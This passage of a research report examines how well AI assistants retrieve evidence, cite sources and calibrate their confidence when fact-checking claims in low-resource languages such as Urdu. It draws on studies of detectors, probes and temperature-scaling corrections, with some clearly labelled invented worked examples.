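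This study included only pairs that a search had already found, so it can't show how many fact-checks a search misses. Both studies also have little data in South Asian scripts other than Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, so their results may not hold for Urdu.

*AfrIFact* (2026) covers ten African languages and is closer to the languages this report covers. It found that even the best embedding models were poor at retrieving documents in a different language from the query. News and cultural documents were easier to retrieve than health documents, which is somewhat encouraging for checking news claims.

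### Where assistants search and what they cite

An assistant could find more evidence by searching in several languages, but current systems often don't do this well. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested ten search agents, which plan and run their own searches, on questions that required evidence in particular languages. Being good at many languages wasn't enough, because the agents often failed to search in all the languages they needed, or did so but couldn't turn the results into a verifiable chain of evidence.

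Consumer products also cite fewer sources in some languages. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three questions about mental health in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

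A shortage of online text can't fully explain the missing sources. ChatGPT cited no sources in 23% of its Japanese answers, and AI Overview cited none in 30% of its Hindi answers, although both languages have far more online text than Twi. Each percentage is based on only 30 answers, and an answer with fewer sources isn't necessarily less accurate. But a user who gets no sources has no easy way to check the verdict.

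The sources may also be in a language the user can't read. Nguyen and colleagues counted a citation as suited to the user's language if its web address had a matching national domain or showed that the page was in that language. By this measure, 37.6% of citations in Twi answers were suitable. Some of the others may have been in Twi, since an address doesn't always show a page's language.

### How much good evidence helps

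The test of 15 models on PolitiFact claims that Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarised gives some idea of how much accuracy depends on evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared models that answered from memory, searched the web or received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. These are some of the macro-F1 scores on PolitiFact's six-point scale:

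| Model | From memory | Web search | Curated summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search helped GPT-4o a great deal but not Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cited a web page in only 14 of 6,137 answers. GPT-4o's improvement depended partly on PolitiFact's fact-checks being online, since 46% of its answers with web search linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim.

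In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a score of 0.90 shows mostly that a model can pick the right summary and copy its label. Retrieval was also easy, with the right summary among the top six for 98% of claims. The study therefore can't establish its conclusion that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and not by how they reason about it. A new rumour in Urdu may have no existing fact-check for a model to copy.

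Search can greatly improve accuracy even when the evidence doesn't state the verdict directly. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged how confident experts are in scientific statements. Its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search online. Such statements are much better documented than most local rumours, so this gain was achieved under good conditions for search.

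### Evidence in another language

An assistant that finds a document in another language still has to read it correctly. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested four agents on difficult English research questions and varied the language of the supporting documents across 12 languages. When the documents were in other languages, even strong retrieval systems found less of the evidence, and the agents became less well calibrated and cited evidence less reliably. The results suggest that the agents had trouble using these documents as well as finding them. This is the most direct evidence that calibration suffers when sources are in another language. But the questions were in English, whereas the woman in Multan would ask in Urdu and often need English sources.

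Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, studied the reading step on real claims by giving the models the evidence directly. The test used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Two small models then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". In two further conditions, the models received the Greek and Romanian claims in machine translation into English. With intact evidence, their accuracy was:

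| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Llama did better than Qwen in English but much worse in Romanian. Translating the Romanian claims into English nearly tripled Llama's accuracy on them, though it remained well below its accuracy on the English claims. Qwen gained less from translation. The claims differ between languages, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

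The scoring makes the results hard to relate to calibration. The set contains no supported claims, and Shah counted only the answer "refuted" as correct. The other 82% of Llama's Romanian answers could be mostly "not enough evidence", which would be unhelpful but cautious, or mostly "supported", which would spread the rumours. The percentages also appear to cover all 190 claims, but 81 of the German claims have a correct label other than "refuted", so some German answers counted as right may have been wrong.

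### False and conflicting evidence

Shah also damaged the evidence in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and altering details in the most similar sentences. Each kind of damage affected either 40% or 70% of the relevant sentences.

Altering details in the relevant sentences lowered accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.0% to 22.1% when 40% of these sentences were altered, and to 16.8% at 70%. Deleting 40% of the most similar sentences lowered it only to 55.8%. Replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered accuracy the least. In German, replacing 40% of the sentences this way lowered Llama's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.8%.

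These falls in accuracy mean different things for calibration. If the key sentences are missing, a careful assistant should answer "not enough evidence", but Shah counts that answer as an error, so part of the fall to 55.8% may be justified caution. Altered evidence is more dangerous because it can make a false claim look true. A model that then answers "supported" may have read the text correctly but been wrong to rely on it.

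The quality of the explanations fell less than the accuracy of the verdicts. An AI judge gave Llama's English explanations an average of 19 out of 25 with intact evidence and 15.5 with the most heavily altered evidence, where accuracy fell to 16.8%. This is unsurprising because the judge assessed only how well the model used the evidence it had, but it means a user can get a well-argued explanation for a wrong verdict.

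Shah didn't measure confidence, so the study can't show whether either model was less sure when its evidence was damaged. Greek and Romanian also have much more text online than Pashto or Amharic, so small models could do even worse in Pashto and Amharic. Leading assistants would probably do much better than these two models in all four languages.

A search may also return pages in different languages that contradict each other. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which version a model chose depended heavily on the language of the question. Gemma 3 27B preferred the Russian version of the facts 84% of the time when the question was in Russian, but never when it was in English or Turkish. With English questions, however, it chose the Chinese version more often than the English one (76% against 69%), so it didn't simply prefer the language of the question.

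If this holds for Urdu, the woman in Multan and her cousin in Manchester could get opposite verdicts from the same pages. The results above don't cover any low-resource languages, so they can't show whether a model would favour or ignore Urdu sources. A calibrated assistant should at least lower its confidence when its sources disagree and it has no good reason to prefer one.

### Does retrieval raise confidence more than accuracy?

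Retrieval can make a model more confident without giving it any useful information. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small open models on English questions. The models received either one passage containing the answer or the same passage plus two others. When the two extra passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, the models' average stated confidence rose, while their calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones got worse. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, calibration worsened most, but confidence stayed about the same.

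Three loosely related articles about the central bank could therefore make an assistant checking the banknote rumour more confident in a verdict that none of them supports. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because the models always had one passage with the right answer, and an assistant might have no such passage when evidence is scarce.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four sets of questions, exceeded 40% for every model. They didn't report a matching test without retrieval alongside these figures, so we can't tell from them how much of the error retrieval caused. ECE was lower, between 17% and 27%, on the set of yes-or-no questions, which are the most like verdicts on a claim. But AUROC on that set was only 0.49 to 0.62, so the models' confidence was little help in finding their mistakes.

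Unhelpful evidence can also stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise get right. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), calibration error rose when none of the retrieved passages helped. On questions the model could answer correctly without retrieval, accuracy dropped and refusals increased. An assistant that finds only irrelevant pages should ignore them and answer from what it learned in training, as Liu and colleagues propose. For a rumour about this month's news, that training usually included nothing relevant, so the assistant should have little confidence in its verdict.

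Models don't reliably abstain when little evidence can be found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the retrieved text contained enough information, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it didn't. Smaller models often made up answers or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

DeVerna and colleagues found a similar weakness in fact-checking. Their models could answer "not enough information", but they often gave a verdict even when retrieval had failed to find the right summary. Many of their abstentions came when the right summary had been found. Retrieval failed for only about 3% of claims, so this hardly affected overall accuracy. In a language where retrieval fails far more often, it would affect many more verdicts.

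### Searching only when the model is unsure

Searching only when the model is unsure saves time and money. The two signals that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* uses for this decision are certainty and consistency. Certainty is usually the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false":

$$\tau = |p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}|$$

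For consistency, the model writes some explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and others on the assumption that it is false. A second model estimates how strongly the two groups contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average contradiction:

$$\gamma = 1 - \bar{\phi}_{\text{contradiction}}$$

A model that knows that Canberra is Australia's capital should mention it even when told to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations will agree. The system then compares both scores with fixed thresholds:

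| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Runs a longer search in several rounds |

On three English test sets, the combined score had a lower ECE than the model's stated confidence in all 15 comparisons. With GPT-4o on the hardest set, the ECE was 30% for the combined score and 40% for stated confidence. According to the paper, the combination was nearly always the best calibrated of the measures tested, but in its results consistency alone had a lower ECE in nine of the 15 cases. The full system also did better than one that used stated confidence to decide when to search. On the hardest set, GPT-4o's F1 on false claims rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

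A threshold that works in English can fail in another language. Suppose a simpler system skips the search whenever the model's confidence is at least 80%, and it checks 100 claims in each language. These numbers are invented:

| Language | Claims answered from memory | Right | Wrong | Errors a search would have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Urdu | 60 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

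The model is overconfident in Urdu, so the system runs a search on fewer Urdu claims than English ones, even though the model makes more errors in Urdu. I assume that a search would fix half the errors in both languages. It would probably fix a smaller share in Urdu if the system searched only Urdu pages. That is a reason to include English pages, as Ahmad and colleagues' results also suggest.

Using two scores doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The model that detects contradictions was trained on English, and if it missed contradictions between Urdu explanations, they would score high on consistency. If certainty were also high, the system would answer from memory. The paper acknowledges that its fixed thresholds may not carry over to other models or subjects, and it didn't test other languages.

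Underconfidence causes the opposite problem. A model like LLaMA3, whose token probabilities were too low in Japanese, would search for evidence on claims it could have judged correctly from memory. The extra searches cost money, and if they return only unhelpful pages, they can also make the verdict worse.

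## Can a model tell when it is wrong in a language it handles poorly?

A model can tell to some extent. When it answers in Urdu or Bengali, its internal states often contain information about whether the answer is right, even though it makes far more mistakes in these languages than in English. The model's stated confidence seems to capture only part of this information. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models answering factual, exam and mathematical questions without searching the web.

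If the woman in Multan gets a wrong verdict on the banknote with "90% confident" attached, there are two possible explanations. The model's internal states may have been the same as they would be for a correct verdict, leaving no signal of the error. In that case, asking for the confidence in a better way won't help, and the model needs better evidence or more training in Urdu. Or the internal states may have differed without changing the stated confidence. A probe can then detect the difference, or further training might teach the model to report it.

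### Detectors in Urdu and Bengali

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) measures how well three detectors separate right answers from wrong ones. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of questions ask for the capital of a place, the country it is in or its official language. Two more sets have multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, in every language except Urdu.

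One detector is a small neural network that reads the model's last layer as the model produces the first token of its answer. For each language, the researchers trained it on 80% of the answers, each marked right or wrong, and tested it on the rest. The other two detectors have the model answer the same question 20 times and measure how well the answers agree, either in wording (SelfCheckGPT) or in meaning (semantic entropy).

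These are the results for the detector that reads the last layer, averaged over the four models:

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | Accuracy, Urdu | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | AUROC, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 26% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 27% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 38% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
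| Science exams | 61% | 42% | – | 0.80 | 0.66 | – |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | – | 0.79 | 0.62 | – |

On the factual questions, accuracy in Urdu was less than half the English figure, but the detector worked almost as well as in English, or slightly better. Datta and colleagues summarise such contrasts with a ratio, where $L$ is the language:

$$\text{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10}\frac{|\text{accuracy}_{\text{English}} - \text{accuracy}_L|}{|\text{AUROC}_{\text{English}} - \text{AUROC}_L|}$$

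A value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. For Mistral-7B on the Urdu questions about countries, the value is 1.53, because accuracy fell from 73% to 5% while AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. This value is imprecise because at 5% accuracy there are only about 25 right answers among the 500 test questions, too few to measure a change of 0.02 in AUROC.

The ratio also doesn't account for a useless detector having an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. On the humanities questions, the models' accuracy was 41 points above guessing in English and fell by 24 points in Bengali. The detector's AUROC was 0.29 above chance in English and fell by 0.17. Both declines are about 59% of the margin above chance. On exam questions, then, the detector got worse about as much as the models did, and it declined much less than the models only on the short factual questions.

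Spelling may explain some of the drop in accuracy on the factual questions, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer. A manual check of 50 Urdu answers about capitals found that this rule mislabeled 10. Most such errors outside English were right answers spelled differently from the reference. On the other two Urdu sets, the rule was right at least 94% of the time, so spelling can't explain the whole pattern.

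In Urdu, SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.67 on capitals, 0.68 on countries and 0.62 on official languages, below the other detector on all three. This suggests that a model's internal states hold information about its errors that its answers don't reveal. But the detector that reads the last layer was trained on about 2,000 marked answers in each set, and the other two had no such training.

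Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up better because a detector chooses between two labels, while the model has to choose its words from a large vocabulary. They also measured entropy, or how widely Mistral-24B spread its probability over possible first tokens, on the questions about capitals. Entropy rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu, so the model's probabilities reflected some of the extra uncertainty.

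### A probe trained only on French

A detector for Urdu would be much cheaper to build if researchers could train it on a language with plenty of marked answers. Kyriakou and colleagues tried this with their probe on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The probe averages the internal states of all the layers at one token, either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. A learned number $w_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ sets that layer's weight in the average, and the weights are positive and add up to one:

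$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

The probe then computes a single score $z$ from the average and converts it into a confidence with the logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A score of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the probe's learned numbers so that its confidence fits French answers that GPT-4.1 has marked right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged. Kyriakou and colleagues then used the probe in five other languages without further training. They chose French so that Spanish would be a close relative and English a more distant language that dominates most models' training.

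For Qwen3 on MKQA, a set of open factual questions, the results at the last token of the answer were:

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained on the same language | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12% |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24% |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 16% |
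| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 16% |

The signal was strongest in Japanese, where the model was right least often, but the probe trained on French missed most of it. So a low AUROC from a probe trained on another language doesn't show that the model lacks a signal in the language being tested.

Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes on each of the other languages and found that, across all pairs, discrimination generally falls with linguistic distance and transfer works best between languages of the same branch and script. The French probe alone doesn't show this pattern clearly, since it did better in Russian than in English. On Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions without answer options, its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five languages. Six languages is also a small sample for establishing a link with distance. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), probes for grammatical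 errors transferred less well between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66), but the correlation weakened to −0.47 without four languages whose probes failed even in their own language.

Calibration depended less on the distance between the two languages than on how similar the model's accuracy was in them. A probe learns from its training answers how often the model is right. If the model is right less often in a new language, the probe's confidence will be too high there, even if it still ranks the answers well.

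Lower accuracy is a sensible but incomplete explanation for the French probe's higher calibration error on Russian answers. On Global-MMLU, Qwen3's accuracy was 27% in French and 22% in Russian, but the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 16% on French answers to 42% on Russian ones. The five-point difference in accuracy can explain only about five points of that rise, so something else about the Russian answers must have shifted the probe's scores.

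None of the six languages is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect the probe to do worse in languages that are more distant or have less training text. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports that a detector reading all of a model's layers still found a strong signal in machine-translated text in one such language, Amharic. But Alvi and colleagues supplied the answers, so the test shows whether a detector can use a model's states to tell true answers from false ones, not whether it can spot the model's own mistakes. In one of the two test sets, the true answers came from the benchmark and the false ones from a small language model, so the detector may also have learned differences in style.

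### Stated confidence compared with the probe

Kyriakou and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 in the language of the question. Qwen3's stated confidence on MKQA had an AUROC of 0.75 in Spanish, 0.72 in Russian and 0.67 in Japanese. These scores were lower than the French probe's in Spanish and Russian but slightly higher in Japanese. The stated confidence therefore reflected a fair amount of the model's internal information about its errors.

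The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 59% in Spanish, 61% in Russian and 72% in Japanese. Only 12% of the Japanese answers were right, so an error that large means that stated confidence averaged at least 60%, and probably more than 80%. Stated confidence was also worse than the probe trained on Japanese at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.87.

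A probe may partly measure how difficult the question is rather than how uncertain the model is about its answer. The French probe already had an AUROC of 0.73 at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, compared with 0.82 at the end of the answer. A probe for news might learn that the model is usually wrong about district officials in southern Punjab. That would be a good reason to abstain on claims about them, but it wouldn't show which of those verdicts were wrong.

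### Why detectors transfer in one study but not the other

Datta and colleagues found much poorer transfer between languages than Kyriakou and colleagues did. They trained one version of their detector, which uses the output of the last layer's attention step, on English answers and then tested it in the other languages. On the questions about capitals, its average AUROC was 0.62 in German, 0.54 in Hindi, 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu. Detectors trained separately on each language had scored between 0.70 and 0.74. A detector trained on all five languages together did almost as well, with 0.67 in Urdu.

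To explain this, they imagine that a single number describes each answer. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. The two groups are easy to separate in either language, but a rule learned from English would misclassify almost every Urdu answer. If the real signal were fully reversed in this way, however, the English detector's AUROC in Urdu would be close to 0. The measured value was 0.52, which is near chance and suggests that the detector relied on features that have little to do with correctness in Urdu.

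Linguistic distance probably explains part of the disagreement, because Urdu is much further from English than Spanish is from French. But it can't explain why transfer depended on the type of question. On questions about countries, the English detector had an AUROC of about 0.62 in Bengali, far below the Bengali detector's 0.83. On science questions, the two were nearly equal, at about 0.62 and 0.64.

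A more likely explanation is which part of the model each detector reads. Datta and colleagues' detector reads the last layer just as the model generates its first token. That token is a letter from A to D in every language on the exam questions, but part of a word in the language's own script on the factual questions. On the factual questions, a detector trained on English may therefore learn patterns specific to English words. Kyriakou and colleagues' probe averages over all layers. Removing the middle layers made the probe worse, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' layer analysis, and removing later layers sometimes improved transfer.

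If this is right, an Urdu detector that uses the middle layers might need less Urdu training data. This is an inference, because the two studies also used different languages, questions and classifiers. A direct test would run both detectors on the same Urdu answers.

### Reasoning in English

A model may also estimate its confidence better if it reasons before it answers. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. A long chain of reasoning before the answer made the stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They conclude that a model has to explore possible answers before its stated confidence can be trusted. Some of the signal may exist without this step, since Kyriakou and colleagues' probe found it in short answers that Qwen3 gave without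 reasoning.

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about a question in a low-resource language, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low- and high-resource languages closed. Methods based on token probabilities worked best in smaller models, while verbalized confidence worked best in larger ones. The result for larger models is encouraging for users of the leading assistants, who can usually see only verbalized confidence.

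*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) may explain why the language of the reasoning matters so much. On questions that depend on knowledge, putting mistakes into a model's reasoning changed the probability of its answer for 4% of items in English but 35% in Yoruba. If answers depend on the written reasoning more often in Yoruba, poor reasoning will do more harm in that language.

Alfarano and colleagues infer that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but have trouble generating text, though other evidence contradicts this, at least for small models. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took models that already reasoned mostly in English and placed a correct English translation of the question at the start of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest mathematical problems rose from 29.3%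 to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu, but hardly changed in English. If the model had understood the Swahili questions, it wouldn't have needed the translation. In one problem, the model ignored the condition that one of the oranges was bad.

The two findings are compatible. Alfarano and colleagues changed the language of the reasoning but not of the question, so a model could have misread the question in both conditions. They also measured how well uncertainty estimates identify errors, and this can improve even if the model still makes many errors. Reasoning in English might help by making misreadings easier to notice. In the problem about oranges, Qwen3-4B wrote "This is confusing" in its reasoning.

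Understanding also varies between models. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across languages was 82% of its accuracy in its best language, compared with 91% for the larger gpt-oss-20b. Larger models may therefore understand most questions in the languages tested, but this may not hold for Pashto, which neither study is known to cover.

### Misreadings that the model doesn't report

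Kang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a model can have a signal and fail to express it. They tried to detect which questions a model had misread, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of misread and understood questions that a method identifies correctly. The results on the easiest mathematical problems were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
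| Probe on the model's internal state | 85.5% | 75.4% |
| Average token probability in the reasoning | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Guessing from how often the model misreads each language | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 61.6% | 50.7% |

Asking either model about its own correctness was less informative than guessing from the language alone. The probe had the advantage of training on marked examples, but average token probability needed them only to set a threshold and still did much better than asking. Models can also show uncertainty in their reasoning but give confident final answers, as Kang and Kim (2026) found in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*.

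The probe also beat average token probability in French, Marathi and Wolof, which weren't in its training data. Like Datta and colleagues' detector, it reads only the last layer, but at the end of reasoning that is mostly in English. This fits the idea that differences in the output language stop a last-layer detector from transferring.

A probe like this could warn that a fact-checking assistant has misread a message and may be checking the wrong claim.

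### Noisy text and facts the model fails to recall

Forwarded messages are also messier than test questions. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained mBERT to label sentences in several languages as simple or complex. When the model skipped the 10% of sentences it was least certain about, macro-F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.85. For text that differs from the training data, they recommend Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while switching off random parts of the network. But in their detailed results, the model's ordinary output probability also did well on nearly all their measures. The languages were mostly well-resourced ones such as French and Spanish, so the study provides little evidence about Urdu messages in Latin letters.

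A wrong answer in one language doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on factual questions in 17 languages, without web search. On one of their two test sets, accuracy rose by 7 points when the models reasoned in the language of the question, by 12 when they reasoned in English, and by 16 when they could choose a language after considering where the fact came from. Reasoning in English is often better than reasoning in the user's language, but another language is sometimes better still.

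Diskind and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their results suggest that an assistant could judge the banknote claim separately in Urdu and English and lower its confidence if the verdicts differ. Matching verdicts would be weak evidence of accuracy if the rumour is newer than the model's training data.

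## Which corrections bring confidence back into line with accuracy?

Rescaling an assistant's confidence separately for each language can remove most of the calibration error, and it requires only a set of answers in that language marked right or wrong. It doesn't make the verdicts more accurate or make confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Reading confidence from other layers of the model can also improve that separation, but only in some models. Nearly all the tests used exam questions, reading comprehension or short requests, so applying their results to news claims is an inference.

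| Correction | What it needs | Calibration | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rescaling for all languages | Marked answers | Improves if the model errs the same way everywhere | Little or no change | No change |
| Separate rescaling for each language | Marked answers in each language | Improves | Little or no change | No change |
| Choosing layers for each language (LACE) | Marked answers in each language and access to the model's internals | Improves | Improves in some models | No change |
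| Label smoothing | Control of the model's training | Usually improves | Not measured | Usually little change |
| Separate abstention threshold for each language | Marked answers in each language | No change | No change | Higher among the answers given |
| Passing doubtful cases to a larger model | A second model | Not measured | Not measured | Improves |

Reasoning in English and probes are further options, and searching in English can improve the evidence itself.

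### Rescaling after training

A model computes a score $z_k$ for each option $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities. **Temperature scaling** divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the temperature that gives the right answers the highest probability on a set of labeled examples. Changing the temperature doesn't change which verdict is most probable.

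When the only options are "true" and "false", this amounts to dividing the log-odds of the confidence by $T$:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The invented Urdu assistant stated 90% confidence in every verdict and was right on 66%. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20 and those of 66% are 0.66, so the correction takes a temperature of about 3.3. But the same temperature also turns the English 90% into 66%, and the English verdicts are right 88% of the time. The English assistant is now underconfident by 22 points, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.106 to 0.154. No other single temperature works for both languages:

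| Temperature | Confidence afterwards | English (88% right) | Urdu (66% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 90% | 2 points too high | 24 points too high |
| 1.1 (fitted to English) | 88% | Correct | 22 points too high |
| 1.8 (fitted to both) | 77% | 11 points too low | 11 points too high |
| 3.3 (fitted to Urdu) | 66% | 22 points too low | Correct |

The temperature of 1.8 looks perfect if the developer pools the languages. 154 of the 200 verdicts, or 77%, are right. This matches the average confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the confidence is wrong in both languages.

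A **separate logistic correction** for each language $L$ avoids this and adds a second adjustment:

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a_L\,\text{logit}(p) + b_L\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a_L$ stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and $b_L$ shifts them all up or down. With $a_L = 1/T$ and $b_L = 0$, this is temperature scaling, which can move confidence towards or away from 50% but not across it. Suppose an assistant's Urdu verdicts are right 66% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 40% of the time when it states 60%. Setting $a_L$ to 0.60 and $b_L$ to −0.65 corrects both, but no temperature can bring 60% down to 40%. A corrected confidence below 50% in a true-or-false verdict means the opposite verdict is more likely to be right.

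In Ahmad and colleagues' Urdu test, GPT-4.1's "true" verdicts were right far more often than its "false" ones. An assistant like this therefore needs a separate correction for each type of verdict, as well as for each language.

**Isotonic regression** sorts the marked answers by confidence and finds the best-fitting series of steps in accuracy, with no step lower than the one before. If answers at 70% confidence are right 60% of the time and an equal number at 80% are right 55% of the time, it merges the two groups and gives both a confidence of 57.5%. Because it doesn't assume a particular curve, it can fit irregular errors that a logistic curve misses. However, it needs more marked answers, and merging groups erases any difference in confidence between them.

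All three methods also work on verbalized confidence, so they don't require access to a model's internals. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so for the first two methods the developer has to cap it at, say, 99%. Marking the answers takes the most work. With 100 marked Urdu verdicts and an observed accuracy of 66%, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and halving it takes 400 verdicts.

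### How well rescaling works

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each model and language on medical exam questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, the latter extended for Arabic.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
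| Qwen, English | 56% | 8.7 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 10.9 | 48.7% | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 3.4 | 24.4% | 4.2% | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 5.7 | 30.8% | 4.2% | 0.58 |

The temperatures removed at least 82% of the calibration error in every case. Both models needed a higher temperature in Arabic than in English, but the questions in the two languages came from different exams, so language may not be the reason.

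After rescaling, Qwen's ECE was lower in Arabic than in English, but its confidence was still much less useful in Arabic. When Mariya kept only the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 10% in English and 35% in Arabic. Jais's confidence was even less useful. After rescaling, 98% of its Arabic answers had a confidence near either 27% or 33%, which made it much like the Urdu assistant that always gives 66% confidence.

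Zhou and colleagues tested applying the same correction to all 15 languages of MMMLU. A single temperature lowered Aya's ECE from 24.4% to 15.4% but raised LLaMA3's slightly, from 22.4% to 23.4%. Isotonic regression lowered Aya's to 9.2% but LLaMA3's only to 20.2%. These results fit the worked example. Aya was overconfident in every language, so lowering its confidence helped in all of them, whereas LLaMA3's confidence was about right in English and too low in German and Japanese.

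### LACE

Since LLaMA3's confidence was often better calibrated before the last layer, Zhou and colleagues built a correction called LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble). For each language $L$, it uses marked examples to find the set of layers $S_L$ that have a lower ECE than the last one. It then averages $\text{Conf}_\ell(x)$, the confidence that each of these layers gives to the model's answer:

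$$\text{Conf}_{\text{LACE}}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{\ell \in S_L} \text{Conf}_\ell(x)$$

The answer still comes from the last layer, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers can then rescale the averaged confidence separately for each language. The results on new MMMLU questions were:

| Method | LLaMA3, ECE | LLaMA3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
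| One set of layers for all languages | 11.8% | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE and temperature scaling | 4.3% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| LACE and isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

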